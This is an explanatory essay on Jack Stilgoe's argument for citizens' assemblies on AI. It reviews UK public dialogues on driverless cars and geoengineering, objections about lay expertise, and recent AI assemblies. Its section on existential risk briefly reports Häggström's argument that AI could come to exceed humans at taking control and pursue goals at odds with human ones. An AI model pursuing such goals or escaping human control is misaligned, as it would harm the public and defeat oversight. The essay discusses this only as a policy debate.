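# Jack Stilgoe's case for public deliberation and citizens' assemblies on AI

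## Who Jack Stilgoe is and what he argues about AI and democracy

Jack Stilgoe is professor of science and technology policy at University College London, where he studies how societies govern new technologies. He argues that too few people, most of them building the technology themselves, decide how artificial intelligence develops, and that the public should have an organised role in those decisions. One way to do this is through a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, drawn by lot to mirror the population, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

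His best-known statement is the August 2024 *Science* essay "AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help." This account draws on his other articles, papers and interviews, and uses only the title of that essay.

### Career and interests

Stilgoe came to AI from science policy. His profile at The Conversation lists earlier work at the think tank Demos and at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He developed a framework for responsible innovation with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council, and the research councils now use it. Responsible innovation means governing research by asking early what a technology is for, who gains and what may go wrong, then adjusting course accordingly. Conventional assessment deals mainly with a product's hazards. Stilgoe argued in *Machine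 learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* for examining process and purpose as well, since people also worry about how and why innovation happens. This puts him close to participatory technology assessment, in which the public joins experts in judging a technology's purposes, benefits and risks.

Before AI was widely discussed, his main test case was the self-driving car. He led Driverless Futures, a publicly funded project on the politics of these vehicles, which began in 2018 according to The Conversation, or 2019 according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *Jack Stilgoe* profile, and ended in 2022. He has also written about a British public dialogue on self-driving cars.

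He also helps to lead Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research programme backed by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding body. The programme lists him as deputy chair for "ecosystem co-ordination". It also funds public participation. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes one such project, Public Voices in AI, which was about how to amplify public voices in the design and use of AI. The project had an advisory panel of members of the public, who wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that they were still not AI experts but were experts in their own lives, and that this kind of knowledge belonged at the heart of decisions about AI.

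Stilgoe is also a past trustee of Involve, according to a June 2022 Royal Institution profile. Involve is a charity that runs public participation and publishes guidance on how to hold citizens' assemblies, so he has helped govern an organisation that does the kind of work he recommends. This is a reason to look for evidence from people without that connection, but not to dismiss his argument. He had voiced his own doubts about public engagement as early as 2014.

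### How a citizens' assembly works

Citizens' assemblies are one type of what political scientists call mini-publics. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, usually of a dozen to a few dozen people, but the name varies with the size of the group and the country, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes run worldwide by public bodies and others.

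Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery, a method called sortition. They draw names at random from the population and usually adjust the draw so that the group matches the country or town by age, sex, region and similar traits. People who accept may differ from those who decline, which is one reason organisers pay members for their time. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* also recommends covering expenses and the care of children or elderly relatives. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, describes groups of forty to eight hundred people who often give forty hours or more.

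Members then learn about the question by reading briefing papers and by hearing and questioning experts, advocates and people with a stake in the outcome. In a well-run assembly, they can also ask for speakers of their own choosing. They then discuss the question in small groups and in full session. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* stresses that independent facilitators should lead the discussion, not the body that commissioned the exercise. An advisory group with a spread of views often oversees the process. At the end, members agree on an output, usually a set of recommendations, and give it to whoever asked the question. The typical costs in Involve's *How to guides* include £20,000 to £30,000 for the meetings and another £15,000 to £25,000 for preparation and design.

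Suppose a government wants to know whether hospitals should let AI systems decide which patients a doctor sees first. A poll would collect the first reactions of perhaps a thousand people, many of whom had never considered the matter. In a consultation, the government would publish a document and invite replies, which would come from whoever had the time and motive to write, including hospital suppliers and campaign groups. A citizens' assembly involves fewer people than a poll and, unlike a consultation, is not open to everyone, but it is meant to find out what a cross-section of people would think if they had studied the question.

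An assembly is harder to distinguish from a public dialogue, the British term for workshops in which members of the public, experts and officials discuss a new technology. Dialogues don't produce binding results, and assemblies seldom do. But an assembly has to agree on recommendations, whereas a dialogue can end with an account of people's hopes and fears, which officials can interpret as they like.

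### The argument

The fullest short version of Stilgoe's case is an article he wrote in mid-2023 for Research Professional News, after the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that Britain would host a summit on AI. Stilgoe (2023) wrote it as a commentary and did not number his steps. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. When scientists meet to govern their own field, they set the agenda themselves.
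2. Warnings from the people who develop AI do not say what to do next.
3. When the industry talks about "democratisation", it tends to mean cheap and easy access to AI, not public decisions about it.
4. Governments that do not know what people care about may end up governing an imaginary technology.

Conclusion: the people likely to use AI, and those whose lives and livelihoods it may disrupt, should help to decide what happens to it.

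Stilgoe's claims about who set the agenda at a meeting and what companies mean by a word are factual. So is his claim about imaginary technologies, though it is a prediction and harder to check. His point about warnings is a claim about authority, that knowing a machine is dangerous does not entitle anyone to choose the remedy for everybody else. His conclusion depends on a more general principle, that people are owed a say in decisions that will change their lives, which a reader could reject while accepting all of his history.

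The history begins in 1974, when biologists declared a moratorium on research with recombinant DNA, the first real genetic engineering, amid talk of rogue superbugs and threats of regulation from Washington. The next year they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed guidelines under which the work could continue. Stilgoe points out that the researchers and innovators whom the guidelines would govern also wrote the agenda for the meeting, which many people remember as a milestone of scientific responsibility. Senator Ted Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate, because the issues went far beyond their technical competence. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private."

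AI had its own Asilomar meeting in 2017. Stilgoe grants that it was more inclusive than the first, but judges that it produced "weak and speculative principles" that have done little to make the technology more ethical. A defender of the Asilomar model could answer that the biologists' guidelines let useful research continue, and that a good result matters more than how it was reached. That answer would not address Kennedy's complaint, which was about who had decided. The criticism that the 2017 principles achieved little is a separate argument, and a weaker one without some account of what a more public meeting would have achieved.

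Stilgoe was referring to warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who resigned from Google over his fears, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Stilgoe credits them with raising important alarms when they did not have to speak out. His premise that such warnings don't say what to do next is too strong, because one of the two big open letters of spring 2023 proposed a next step in its title, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The premise holds up better as a claim about who has the standing to decide what to do. Hinton's expertise is a good reason to believe him about the danger, but a much poorer reason to let him choose between a pause, a licence and a ban.

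Stilgoe wrote only that people in Silicon Valley "tend to" use "democratisation" in the thinner sense, which is consistent with a few exceptions. Ovadya reports that Meta ran a deliberation across 32 countries and 19 languages, and that OpenAI launched grants for ten projects on democratic ways to govern and align AI, a programme Ovadya advises. These were pilots that the companies chose to hold, on questions they selected.

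Stilgoe's work on self-driving cars best illustrates what it would mean to govern an imaginary technology. In *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022) describe how much of the ethical debate about these cars centred on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to kill when somebody must die. More than two million people answered an online study of such dilemmas. In 2018, a senior technology executive told one of the two researchers that, for regulation, "the question is: do we kill the nun or the baby?" They argue that this framing does not reflect how the vehicles work and only distracts policymakers. The case is also a warning for anyone who wants more participation, because involving two million people did not help when somebody else had chosen the question.

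The same paper contains an example of what scholars call the deficit model, the assumption that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge of it and will accept it once informed. When a European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles began its work, a senior official told the members not to discuss whether automation was desirable or feasible. The main objective was to raise the public's trust and acceptance, an approach that treats people's concerns as little more than an obstacle.

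None of this is yet an argument for citizens' assemblies. The 2023 article asks for "some real democracy" and for a summit that hears more than scientists and entrepreneurs, but it does not mention sortition. Kennedy was an elected senator, and his complaint supports control by a legislature at least as well as control by a group drawn by lot. Stilgoe himself has sounded content with that. In a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, he said he would love to see governments take control of self-driving cars and make them work for the public. The title of the 2024 essay relies on a further premise, that a small group chosen by lot can speak for the public in a way that elected politicians, for some questions, cannot. Ovadya offers one version of this premise, in which the members resemble the population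 more closely than a parliament does, have time to study, and have no election to win. Much of the dispute over Stilgoe's proposal depends on whether this is true in practice, which is an empirical question.

### Rules inside the machine and rules outside it

Stilgoe and Mladenović's deeper objection is to the trolley problem's assumption that the rules worth arguing about are the ones programmed into the vehicle. They care more about the rules that regulate the technology from outside, and they list the neglected questions: "Who wins? Who loses? Who decides? Who pays?"

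The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber car in autonomous mode in 2018, illustrates the difference. Stilgoe and Mladenović trace the crash to choices by Uber's managers and engineers about acceptable safety, including how the car's software should balance false alarms against missed obstacles. That balance was a rule inside the machine, while rules outside it should determine whether a company may set the balance alone and test the result on a public road among people who never agreed to the experiment.

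In a conventional program, an engineer writes the rules, and an outsider can in principle read them. In his paper on machine learning, Stilgoe explains that developers of self-driving cars could not list every situation a car might face, so they turned to software that derives its own rules from large amounts of data. The behavior of such software may be hard to explain, and even the people who built it then have difficulty inspecting its rules. Oversight therefore depends more on measures outside the software. Stilgoe argues hardest for data sharing, so that regulators and the public can learn from a crash along with the company.

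The distinction also applies to today's general-purpose AI, where the inside question is called alignment, which means choosing a set of principles and getting a system to act on them. Ovadya would like representative groups to help choose the principles, and imagines a company convening one every quarter to update those its models follow. A company could do this in good faith and still not address the outside questions, such as whether to build the next system at all or who bears the losses when it displaces workers. In Stilgoe's view, such an exercise would be worth having but would leave out most of the political questions.

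Timing makes this harder. Stilgoe and Mladenović cite David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma: the more people discover about a technology's effects, the harder it becomes to steer. If an assembly meets early, its members have to discuss something they have barely encountered, but if it waits, the important choices may already have been made. Stilgoe and Mladenović answer that people can anticipate without claiming to predict. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how early an assembly needs to meet.

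### Existential risk

The most contested part of the 2023 article concerns existential risk, here meaning the possibility that humans lose control of AI and go extinct or nearly so. Stilgoe told governments not to fixate on "utopian dreams or existential risks". He wrote that science-fiction scenarios had become a "useful displacement activity" for those who would rather not confront present dangers, meaning systems that already make biased, unreliable and unaccountable decisions.

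He had already said in the 2017 interview that the balance lay "far too much" towards the speculative and long-term, partly because long-term risk offers engineers such interesting problems. When scientists gather to assess a danger, he said, they typically frame it so that the solution is scientific or technical. In discussions of superintelligence, the proposed solution was normally more AI, delivered by engineers, with politicians left out.

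This last observation repeats the point about Asilomar, and it holds whether or not the danger is real. The claim about distraction is more open to dispute. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who takes loss of control seriously, responds to it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, citing a different 2024 article in which Stilgoe complains that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". Häggström points out that this assumes a fixed supply of attention. Alarm about extinction might instead make people more interested in all of AI's effects, including present harms. The early evidence he reviews tends to support this. Attention and resources for work on present harms rose over the rest of 2023, after the open letters, and in an experiment, people who were first exposed to concerns about AI safety gave more support to tackling present harms. Häggström calls none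 of this evidence conclusive, and other AI developments in 2023 could explain the rise, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that concern about AI safety displaces concern about present harms.

Häggström also replies that the danger may be real, and that calling it a distraction assumes it is not. He argues, without claiming proof, that machines can in principle far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking control, that they may do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may pursue goals that don't match human ones unless developers make sure they do. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes that the larger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The principle doesn't specify how low the bar should go, but it does shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wants the subject dropped. In 2017, an interviewer mentioned to Stilgoe that some researchers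 thought superintelligence was centuries away or impossible. By mid-2024, Häggström could report estimates of less than ten years from people at and around the leading laboratories, which made the risk harder to dismiss as speculative.

A reader can reject Stilgoe's view of existential risk and still accept his case for public deliberation. Ovadya holds a similar position. He wants representative deliberation because he worries about misaligned autonomous systems and AI-assisted biological attacks. Anyone who expects AI to escape human control has, if anything, a stronger reason to object when a few companies take that risk on everyone's behalf. Häggström regards the two camps as natural allies because both want a fast-moving industry to be more cautious.

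The 2023 article also contains some tension. Stilgoe asks governments to find out what people really care about, and in the same sentence tells them not to focus on existential risk. If a randomly selected group of citizens heard the evidence and ranked loss of control over AI as its top concern, his own argument would require ministers to listen.

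## What British public dialogues on new technologies did and found

Stilgoe helped run a public dialogue about self-driving vehicles and the consultation around a geoengineering experiment, both much like the exercises he recommends. He also draws on an earlier dialogue about synthetic biology. None of the three was a citizens' assembly and only the first involved AI, but they are the best guide to what he thinks the public can contribute.

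Sciencewise, a programme that dates from 2004, supports many British dialogues. The government's science department now funds it through UKRI. Weeks, who directs the programme, writes in *Sciencewise* (2026) that it can provide up to half of a project's funding, as well as a specialist adviser. Sciencewise also requires whoever starts a dialogue to be potentially willing and able to change their mind.

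### The self-driving vehicle dialogue

The Department for Transport commissioned the dialogue with Sciencewise. Traverse, a consultancy, ran it with researchers from University College London, including Stilgoe and Tom Cohen. The official report, *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019), uses the government's term "connected and automated vehicles", or CAVs. Between October and December 2018, about 30 people in each of five places (Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes) came to an evening, a full day and a half-day of workshops. In all, 158 people completed at least two of the three sessions. Recruiters used quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and social class, and looked for a mix of drivers and non-drivers. They described the topic only as "The future of transport", so that enthusiasts for the technology would not fill the places.

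Participants questioned engineers, academics and officials. Each then chose five concerns from a list of 33, such as affordability or road safety, and judged whether three imagined futures would be better or worse than today on those points. They voted by keypad at the end of each workshop. In three locations, some participants also tried the technology, which no Sciencewise dialogue had offered before. Nine people in Leeds used a simulator, nearly everyone at Millbrook rode in an automated car with a safety driver, and the Milton Keynes group travelled in pods at about ten miles an hour. For some, the ride made a driverless future seem further away. Participants generally expected such vehicles to take at least 20 to 30 years to become common.

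Their discussions came down to four questions.

- **Will it be safe?** Almost everyone thought that a fully automated road network would be safer than one that mixed human and automated drivers, so the worry was about the years in between. People also feared hacking, and some were surprised that companies were already testing on public roads.
- **Will it be available to all?** Participants saw disabled people as the main potential winners. They doubted that this would happen if developers pursued the biggest markets instead of the greatest needs, and they expected rural areas to wait longest.
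- **Who will be in control?** This meant the steering wheel, but also the freedom to choose a route, own a car or refuse the technology altogether. One person in Stilgoe's group said that cars had been "liberating for the working classes" and that this seemed to restrict choice.
- **How do we get there?** People asked who would pay to adapt the roads and what would happen to those who drive for a living.

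The trolley problem came up in some groups, but nobody discussed it at length.

In the last workshop, participants wrote principles for government, which McCool condensed into six conditions: proof of safety and security, benefits open to everyone, gains for society and for jobs, personal control over transport choices, clear accountability, and new oversight bodies. The last is the most interesting because participants raised the role of government themselves, after the organisers had given that question a lower priority to make room for one about sharing vehicles. Participants did not trust companies to put safety before a race to market, or the government to restrain those companies, and they wanted a new regulator with members from outside industry and government.

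As specialists answered one question, participants moved on to harder ones, so more information did not simply make them more comfortable. Insurance was an exception. People who heard from a specialist that Parliament had already legislated on liability, and that vehicle data could show who was at fault, mostly stopped worrying about it, while those who had no such conversation went on worrying. The deficit model explains the concern about insurance, which came from missing facts. It doesn't explain the concern about who would benefit, which no specialist could settle because nobody had decided it yet.

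Participants were also more positive in their votes than in their discussions. At every stage, most said the technology would be good for society, but they spent the discussions on what might go wrong. About half never changed their vote on that question. A minister quoting the votes and a critic quoting the discussions would both be accurate. When the report came out, Stilgoe complained mildly that George Freeman, then a transport minister, had emphasised the positive findings.

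McCool cautions that the findings, from 158 participants, illustrate public views but do not measure them. The organisers expected older and rural people to be more resistant and found no strong pattern, but the groups were too small to rule one out. Few of the specialists knew much about social effects, and participants were sceptical of what they heard on that subject. The head of the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles chaired the group that oversaw the materials. The group's members included Ford, a driverless-software company, Age UK, and charities for road safety and cycling. The members represented a reasonable spread of interests, although the chair's job was to help bring the technology about.

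*The use of public engagement for technological innovation* (d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), a review for the government, found that few engagement exercises on new technology are formally evaluated. The consultancy 3KQ did independently evaluate this dialogue, in the Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), while the Centre was still drafting its strategy. The evaluators thought the dialogue was unlikely to change the strategy's goals substantively. It was influencing the strategy's wording and the Centre's plans for communicating with the public, and officials were using the findings to argue for making safety and security central to future budgets. Its influence was limited partly because the department's social research team had planned it, while the Centre, which would have to act on the results, was slightly removed from the work. The evaluation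 ended in August 2019, too early to detect any slower effects.

### Users or citizens

Stilgoe wrote in 2019 that earlier research had mostly treated people as potential consumers of self-driving cars, whereas he and his colleagues had treated them as citizens. Stilgoe and Cohen made this into a general argument in *Rejecting acceptance* (2021), which analysed two large dialogues they had taken part in. They describe a standard model of public engagement, in which people become aware of a technology, then accept it, then adopt it. They criticise this model for treating members of the public as users and for presuming that the technology is already well defined.

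The 2018 dialogue contains examples of both. In the sessions on sharing, organisers asked participants how much cheaper a shared journey would have to be before they gave up their current transport. Some said 25 per cent, others 40 to 50 per cent, and a few said it would have to be free. Those answers are useful to a company setting fares. The same participants also asked who should pay for new roads, and some thought the money would do more good in ordinary public transport, a view nobody can express by choosing whether to buy a ride.

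As for the second fault, the three demonstrations suggested different futures. The pods made people think of airport shuttles and park-and-ride schemes, the simulator suggested a car that could do almost anything, and the test car still needed a driver ready to take over. Anyone who asks whether the public accepts "the technology" assumes that somebody has already chosen among these futures.

Officials could fairly say they had seen the problem. They deliberately called the exercise a dialogue on "acceptability" rather than "acceptance" because, the evaluators explain, acceptability concerns whether a technology is desirable and has to be earned. Yet the head of the Centre wrote in the report's foreword that the country could be confident of getting the full benefits only by building public trust, which assumes the benefits exist. Many participants thought automation was coming whatever they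 said, but still wanted a say in how it came.

The older habit of trying to educate the public has persisted. One interviewee for *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* said that changing the world for the better would require "educating the public". A later UK government exercise on self-driving vehicles, held in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, ended with advice on how to increase people's knowledge of the technology and make its introduction acceptable. After the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set a safety benchmark, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues recommended that the Department for Transport commission more research on how to communicate it. People do need to know what a safety standard means, but these examples fit the view of Stilgoe and two colleagues (2014) that the shift from public "understanding" of science to public "engagement" had been gradual and incomplete.

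Acceptance can also be a good result. Weeks's leading example of success is a 2012 dialogue on an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator commissioned the dialogue, which gathered views from more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other interested people and groups. Parliament approved the technique in 2015 with little controversy, which Weeks attributes to the dialogue. As the programme's director, Weeks is not the most detached judge of its success, and the dialogue was only one part of a long scientific and ethical review. Still, Stilgoe and Cohen could accept the process Weeks describes, in which people voiced objections, regulators wrote rules that dealt with them, and the rules led to public acceptance.

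Stilgoe and Cohen argue that a dialogue can shift settled ideas about a technology and about the public, but only if policymakers are open to that. They would therefore stop grading dialogues one at a time and ask whether the governance of a technology as a whole takes place "in dialogue". This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because it gives no obvious way to tell when a government has failed it. The complaint that dialogues serve the institutions that pay for them starts from the same weakness.

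### Geoengineering, synthetic biology and the question of purpose

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British research project on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, roughly as a large volcanic eruption does. The team proposed to fly a tethered balloon outdoors to study how a balloon system for delivering the particles would behave. The public research councils that funded the project postponed the test while the team consulted people about it.

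Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, report the results of the stakeholder consultation, which consisted of 29 interviews and a workshop for 15 people. The interviewees were twelve people from environmental and humanitarian groups, eleven scientists and six others. The researchers looked for critical but constructive people and asked them to recommend more, so the results cannot show what the British public thought. Other researchers held separate workshops for that purpose. Bellamy and Lezaun (2015), in *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, list three, in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, with about ten people in each.

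The stakeholders agreed, more than the researchers had expected, that the balloon posed no direct environmental risk. They also agreed that the test was contentious, because they saw the balloon as a step towards a technology that might one day alter the climate of the whole planet. "The purpose was the problem," one of them said. A patent application added to the controversy. It covered the balloon technology, dated from before the project began and named two SPICE researchers as inventors, although neither held the rights. The team eventually cancelled the test, citing gaps in the governance of such research and uncertainty about intellectual property, not public opposition. The consultation brought out objections that the universities' ethics committees had missed when they approved the experiment.

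Stilgoe and colleagues connect this with an earlier public dialogue on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, which they cite as evidence of what people ask when a technology is young. Its report distilled the public's concerns into five questions for scientists:

1. What is the purpose of the work?
2. Why do the scientists want to do it?
3. What will they gain from it?
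4. What else will it do?
5. How do they know that they are right?

The first three are about motive, and the last is about overconfidence. Only the fourth is about side effects, which regulators normally focus on. Stilgoe and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot exempt research from public scrutiny just because it takes place indoors or is physically harmless.

Scrutinising the purpose of research could hold back valuable knowledge about whether geoengineering would work, and the paper acknowledges the argument that not knowing is the greater risk. Such scrutiny also falls hardest on researchers who state their purpose. Stilgoe and colleagues mention E-PEACE, an outdoor cloud experiment clearly relevant to geoengineering, which attracted less attention because its researchers did not label it as geoengineering. Rewarding vagueness in this way is a flaw. The paper proposes continued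 discussion as the remedy, but a sceptic would want a definition of what counts as geoengineering research.

Organisers can also steer the answers. In 2010 the Natural Environment Research Council and its partners held *Experiment Earth?*, a larger dialogue on geoengineering. According to a later critique described by Bellamy and Lezaun, facilitators often framed people's choices in terms of a climate emergency. This made research look more acceptable than it might otherwise have. Comparing particle injection to a volcano probably also influenced people's answers by making the technique sound natural. Later organisers widened the discussion to include other ways of dealing with climate change.

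### Two comparable cases

Stilgoe's own dialogues differ from two other well-known British exercises in who took part. Both are comparable cases and not part of his work.

In the summer of 2003, the government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could come to a local meeting, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Because open meetings attract people with strong views, the organisers also recruited 77 people for small closed groups. These people were less hostile at first but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more. Their responses are more useful for designing an assembly, since they had not volunteered out of conviction. In 2004 ministers approved one type of modified maize, with conditions, and its maker then withdrew it.

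The 2022 citizens' jury on embryo editing instead chose people because they had a stake in the issue. Curato, Parry and van Dijk evaluated it in *UK Citizens’ Jury on Human Embryo Editing*. The organisers picked 21 people with genetic conditions in themselves or their families from about 100 eligible applicants. The process was called a citizens' jury and used the methods of one, but it did not select jurors by lot. Involve, of which Stilgoe is a past trustee, led the facilitation. Over four days the jurors considered whether there were any circumstances in which a British government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. All of them concluded that the government should consider debating it, although a minority thought this was not the time, and others wanted strong conditions first.

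The unanimous vote is less impressive than it sounds because the question was so cautious. Some jurors suspected that the wording tilted the vote towards yes, and it would be hard to say that no circumstances could justify even considering a change. Curato and colleagues noticed that when jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to healthcare, the point made little headway in the table discussions. It reached the final recommendations after those jurors pressed it and the facilitators and expert leads took it up. Wellcome Connecting Science, a research and education body, had commissioned the jury, so ministers were not obliged to respond.

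Stilgoe wants both AI's likely users and people whose livelihoods it may disrupt to have a say. A random sample would include few illustrators or call-centre workers, and a jury of such workers could not speak for everyone else, so an organiser has to choose one or hold both.

### From driverless cars to AI

The synthetic biology questions could be put to an AI company unchanged. The 2018 participants' doubts about a race to market and about who would benefit also apply to AI, as does their sense that the technology was inevitable. Anyone who convenes an assembly on AI should expect members to think AI is inevitable, and should tell them plainly which decisions are still open.

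The differences are mostly about power. SPICE depended on public money, so its funders could postpone the test for discussion. Private companies build most advanced AI, and no research council can hold up their work. These companies can choose to involve the public, as DeepMind did when it worked with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, on a citizens' jury about the ethical use of AI. D'Angelo and colleagues found no formal assessment of that project, only anecdotal evidence that the jurors felt better informed.

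AI is also already in wide use, so members of an assembly would find it easier to picture in their own lives. In 2018 people struggled to do this with self-driving vehicles until the organisers gave them scenarios or a ride, whereas most people could now describe an encounter with a chatbot. But assembly members would often be discussing the terms on which to use something their employer, school or doctor has already adopted, with less chance to ask whether it should exist.

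Borders also limit which recommendations the British government can act on. Britain can decide which vehicles may drive on its roads, wherever they come from, and it has similar authority over AI in its hospitals, courts and schools. A health minister who commissioned an assembly on AI in hospitals could act on nearly everything it recommended, and so could meet Sciencewise's condition of being able to change course. But no British minister can decide whether companies in California or China build more powerful systems. On that question, an assembly could at most advise the government on what to argue for abroad.

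## Objections about expertise and speed, and the replies

Even an assembly that only advises has to understand its subject and finish before the subject changes. Critics doubt that ordinary people can do either with AI.

### Can outsiders understand AI?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the objection bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). According to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023), Schmidt thought nobody outside the industry knew enough to define "reasonable boundaries" for AI. He expected early government rules to be too restrictive, and preferred that the main companies agree not to race to the bottom.

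Schmidt's objection has some force, even though he used to run Google. Companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, and a rule written without that knowledge may ban something harmless while missing something dangerous. Schmidt was talking about governments, which can at least hire engineers, and if he is right about them, forty people drawn by lot have little chance of writing better rules.

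Sceptics also argue that the public has misjudged technologies before, and that an assembly would turn similar mistakes about AI into policy. Many people have refused vaccines that work, opposed genetically modified food that scientists found safe to eat, and feared nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity.

Supporters usually answer that these are the opinions of people who never studied the subject, whereas assembly members study it. That answer is incomplete, because study can move people either way, and the direction doesn't show whether they ended up right. The recruited groups in *GM Nation?* grew more worried about genetically modified crops as they learned more. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, reports the opposite for a deliberative poll on AI, which surveyed people before and after they studied and discussed the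 issue. Participants considered using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions, and they became more supportive overall once they knew more about the three cases.

A better answer is that the historical cases mix two kinds of question. One kind is factual and has a right answer, such as whether a vaccine causes autism. The other is partly about what people want, such as whether a few seed companies should own the crops a country depends on. Someone can be mistaken about food safety and still deserve a say in who owns the crops.

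*Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, from DemocracyNext's newsletter, makes the main reply to Schmidt. It argues that experts can tell us what is possible but that the rest needs public deliberation. Schmidt's own phrase supports this argument because engineers can say where a boundary could go but have no special knowledge of what is "reasonable".

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why no other expert can make these value judgements instead. Two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous can do a biopsy, but no such test exists for two moral philosophers who disagree, and there is no agreed way to identify moral experts. This is also a problem for supporters of assemblies, whose members aren't moral experts either. Schuster and Kilov distinguish between accepting a decision because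 it is probably correct and accepting it because it came from a fair procedure, as people accept an election their side lost. An assembly's judgements about values need to be justified by the fairness of its procedure.

Questions about what AI should do can't be fully separated from questions about what it can do, though. Nobody can sensibly say how a hospital should use AI without a rough idea of what it can do there and how often it fails. The reply therefore works only if ordinary people can learn that much in the time they have.

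### Assemblies that have tried

In October 2023, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes ran what Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) reports that forty randomly selected people from 21 states met by video over eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and discussed systems built on search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data.

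Members saw both benefits and risks in AI. They valued its help with medical diagnosis, for example, but worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when a system causes harm. They also came to agree that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Zhang reports that this consensus formed organically. The reply to Schmidt relies on the same distinction between technical correctness and harm.

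There is less direct evidence on competence. By the end, nearly all members said they were informed enough to tell someone what AI is and what it does. That measures their confidence, and people who have listened to experts for eight days may well feel more informed than they are. Zhang, whose work challenges what Eric Schmidt said on television, held a fellowship from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy Schmidt co-founded and funded.

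A citizens' jury in Brussels had a narrower subject, an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough power for everyone. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) reports that online and street campaigns produced 100 volunteers, from whom the organisers chose 20 by sortition. Fourteen came to the first session, twelve to the second and nine to the last. Each session lasted eight hours, so jurors who attended all three gave 24 hours. They heard a computer scientist and a legal scholar, wrote short stories about good and bad futures, and decided which fictional households should get power first.

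The jurors finished with seven principles for the system. It should, for example, guarantee everyone's primary needs, favour the disadvantaged, and let users object to its decisions. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that these resemble the abstract lists that expert committees produce. They blame the project more than the jurors, who repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, which nobody could answer because the system didn't exist.

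Those were good questions, and modest evidence of competence. But the jury is weak evidence of whether citizens can judge what AI is for, because the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. One juror noticed and complained of bias. Pop Stefanija and Heyman accept that the question was legitimate, but say they needed a narrower one because their work was part of an AI-focused project.

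The third case took place in Britain alongside the November 2023 summit, whose guest list Stilgoe had wanted to widen. Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced a group of 12, but 11 people took part. According to Tennison and Davies in *Let’s give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation selected them at random to reflect the country, including its range of familiarity with AI. Over four days they attended sessions of the AI Fringe events around the summit, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream.

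Davies (2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Some were general, such as transparency "at all times". Others had more substance: a global governing body that includes citizens, an employer-funded programme for retraining workers, and something like a flight recorder for AI models, which would protect companies' secrets but allow disclosure after a failure. The panel also reviewed the summit. Its members wanted more about climate, present harms and the power technologists hold. Those topics are close to Stilgoe's own list, unlike the members' call for practical safety measures against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. A panel of eleven people can't show what the public thinks, but its members did not have to choose between present and catastrophic dangers.

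Tennison and Davies, who helped organise the panel, say that members were afraid at first and became more hopeful as they learned what the tools could not do. Members found, for example, that ChatGPT couldn't answer a question about that day's weather because its training data ended at a certain date. This was correct and made the software seem less magical, but it quickly went out of date because ChatGPT can now search the web.

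New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a newer assembly on a more practical question. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

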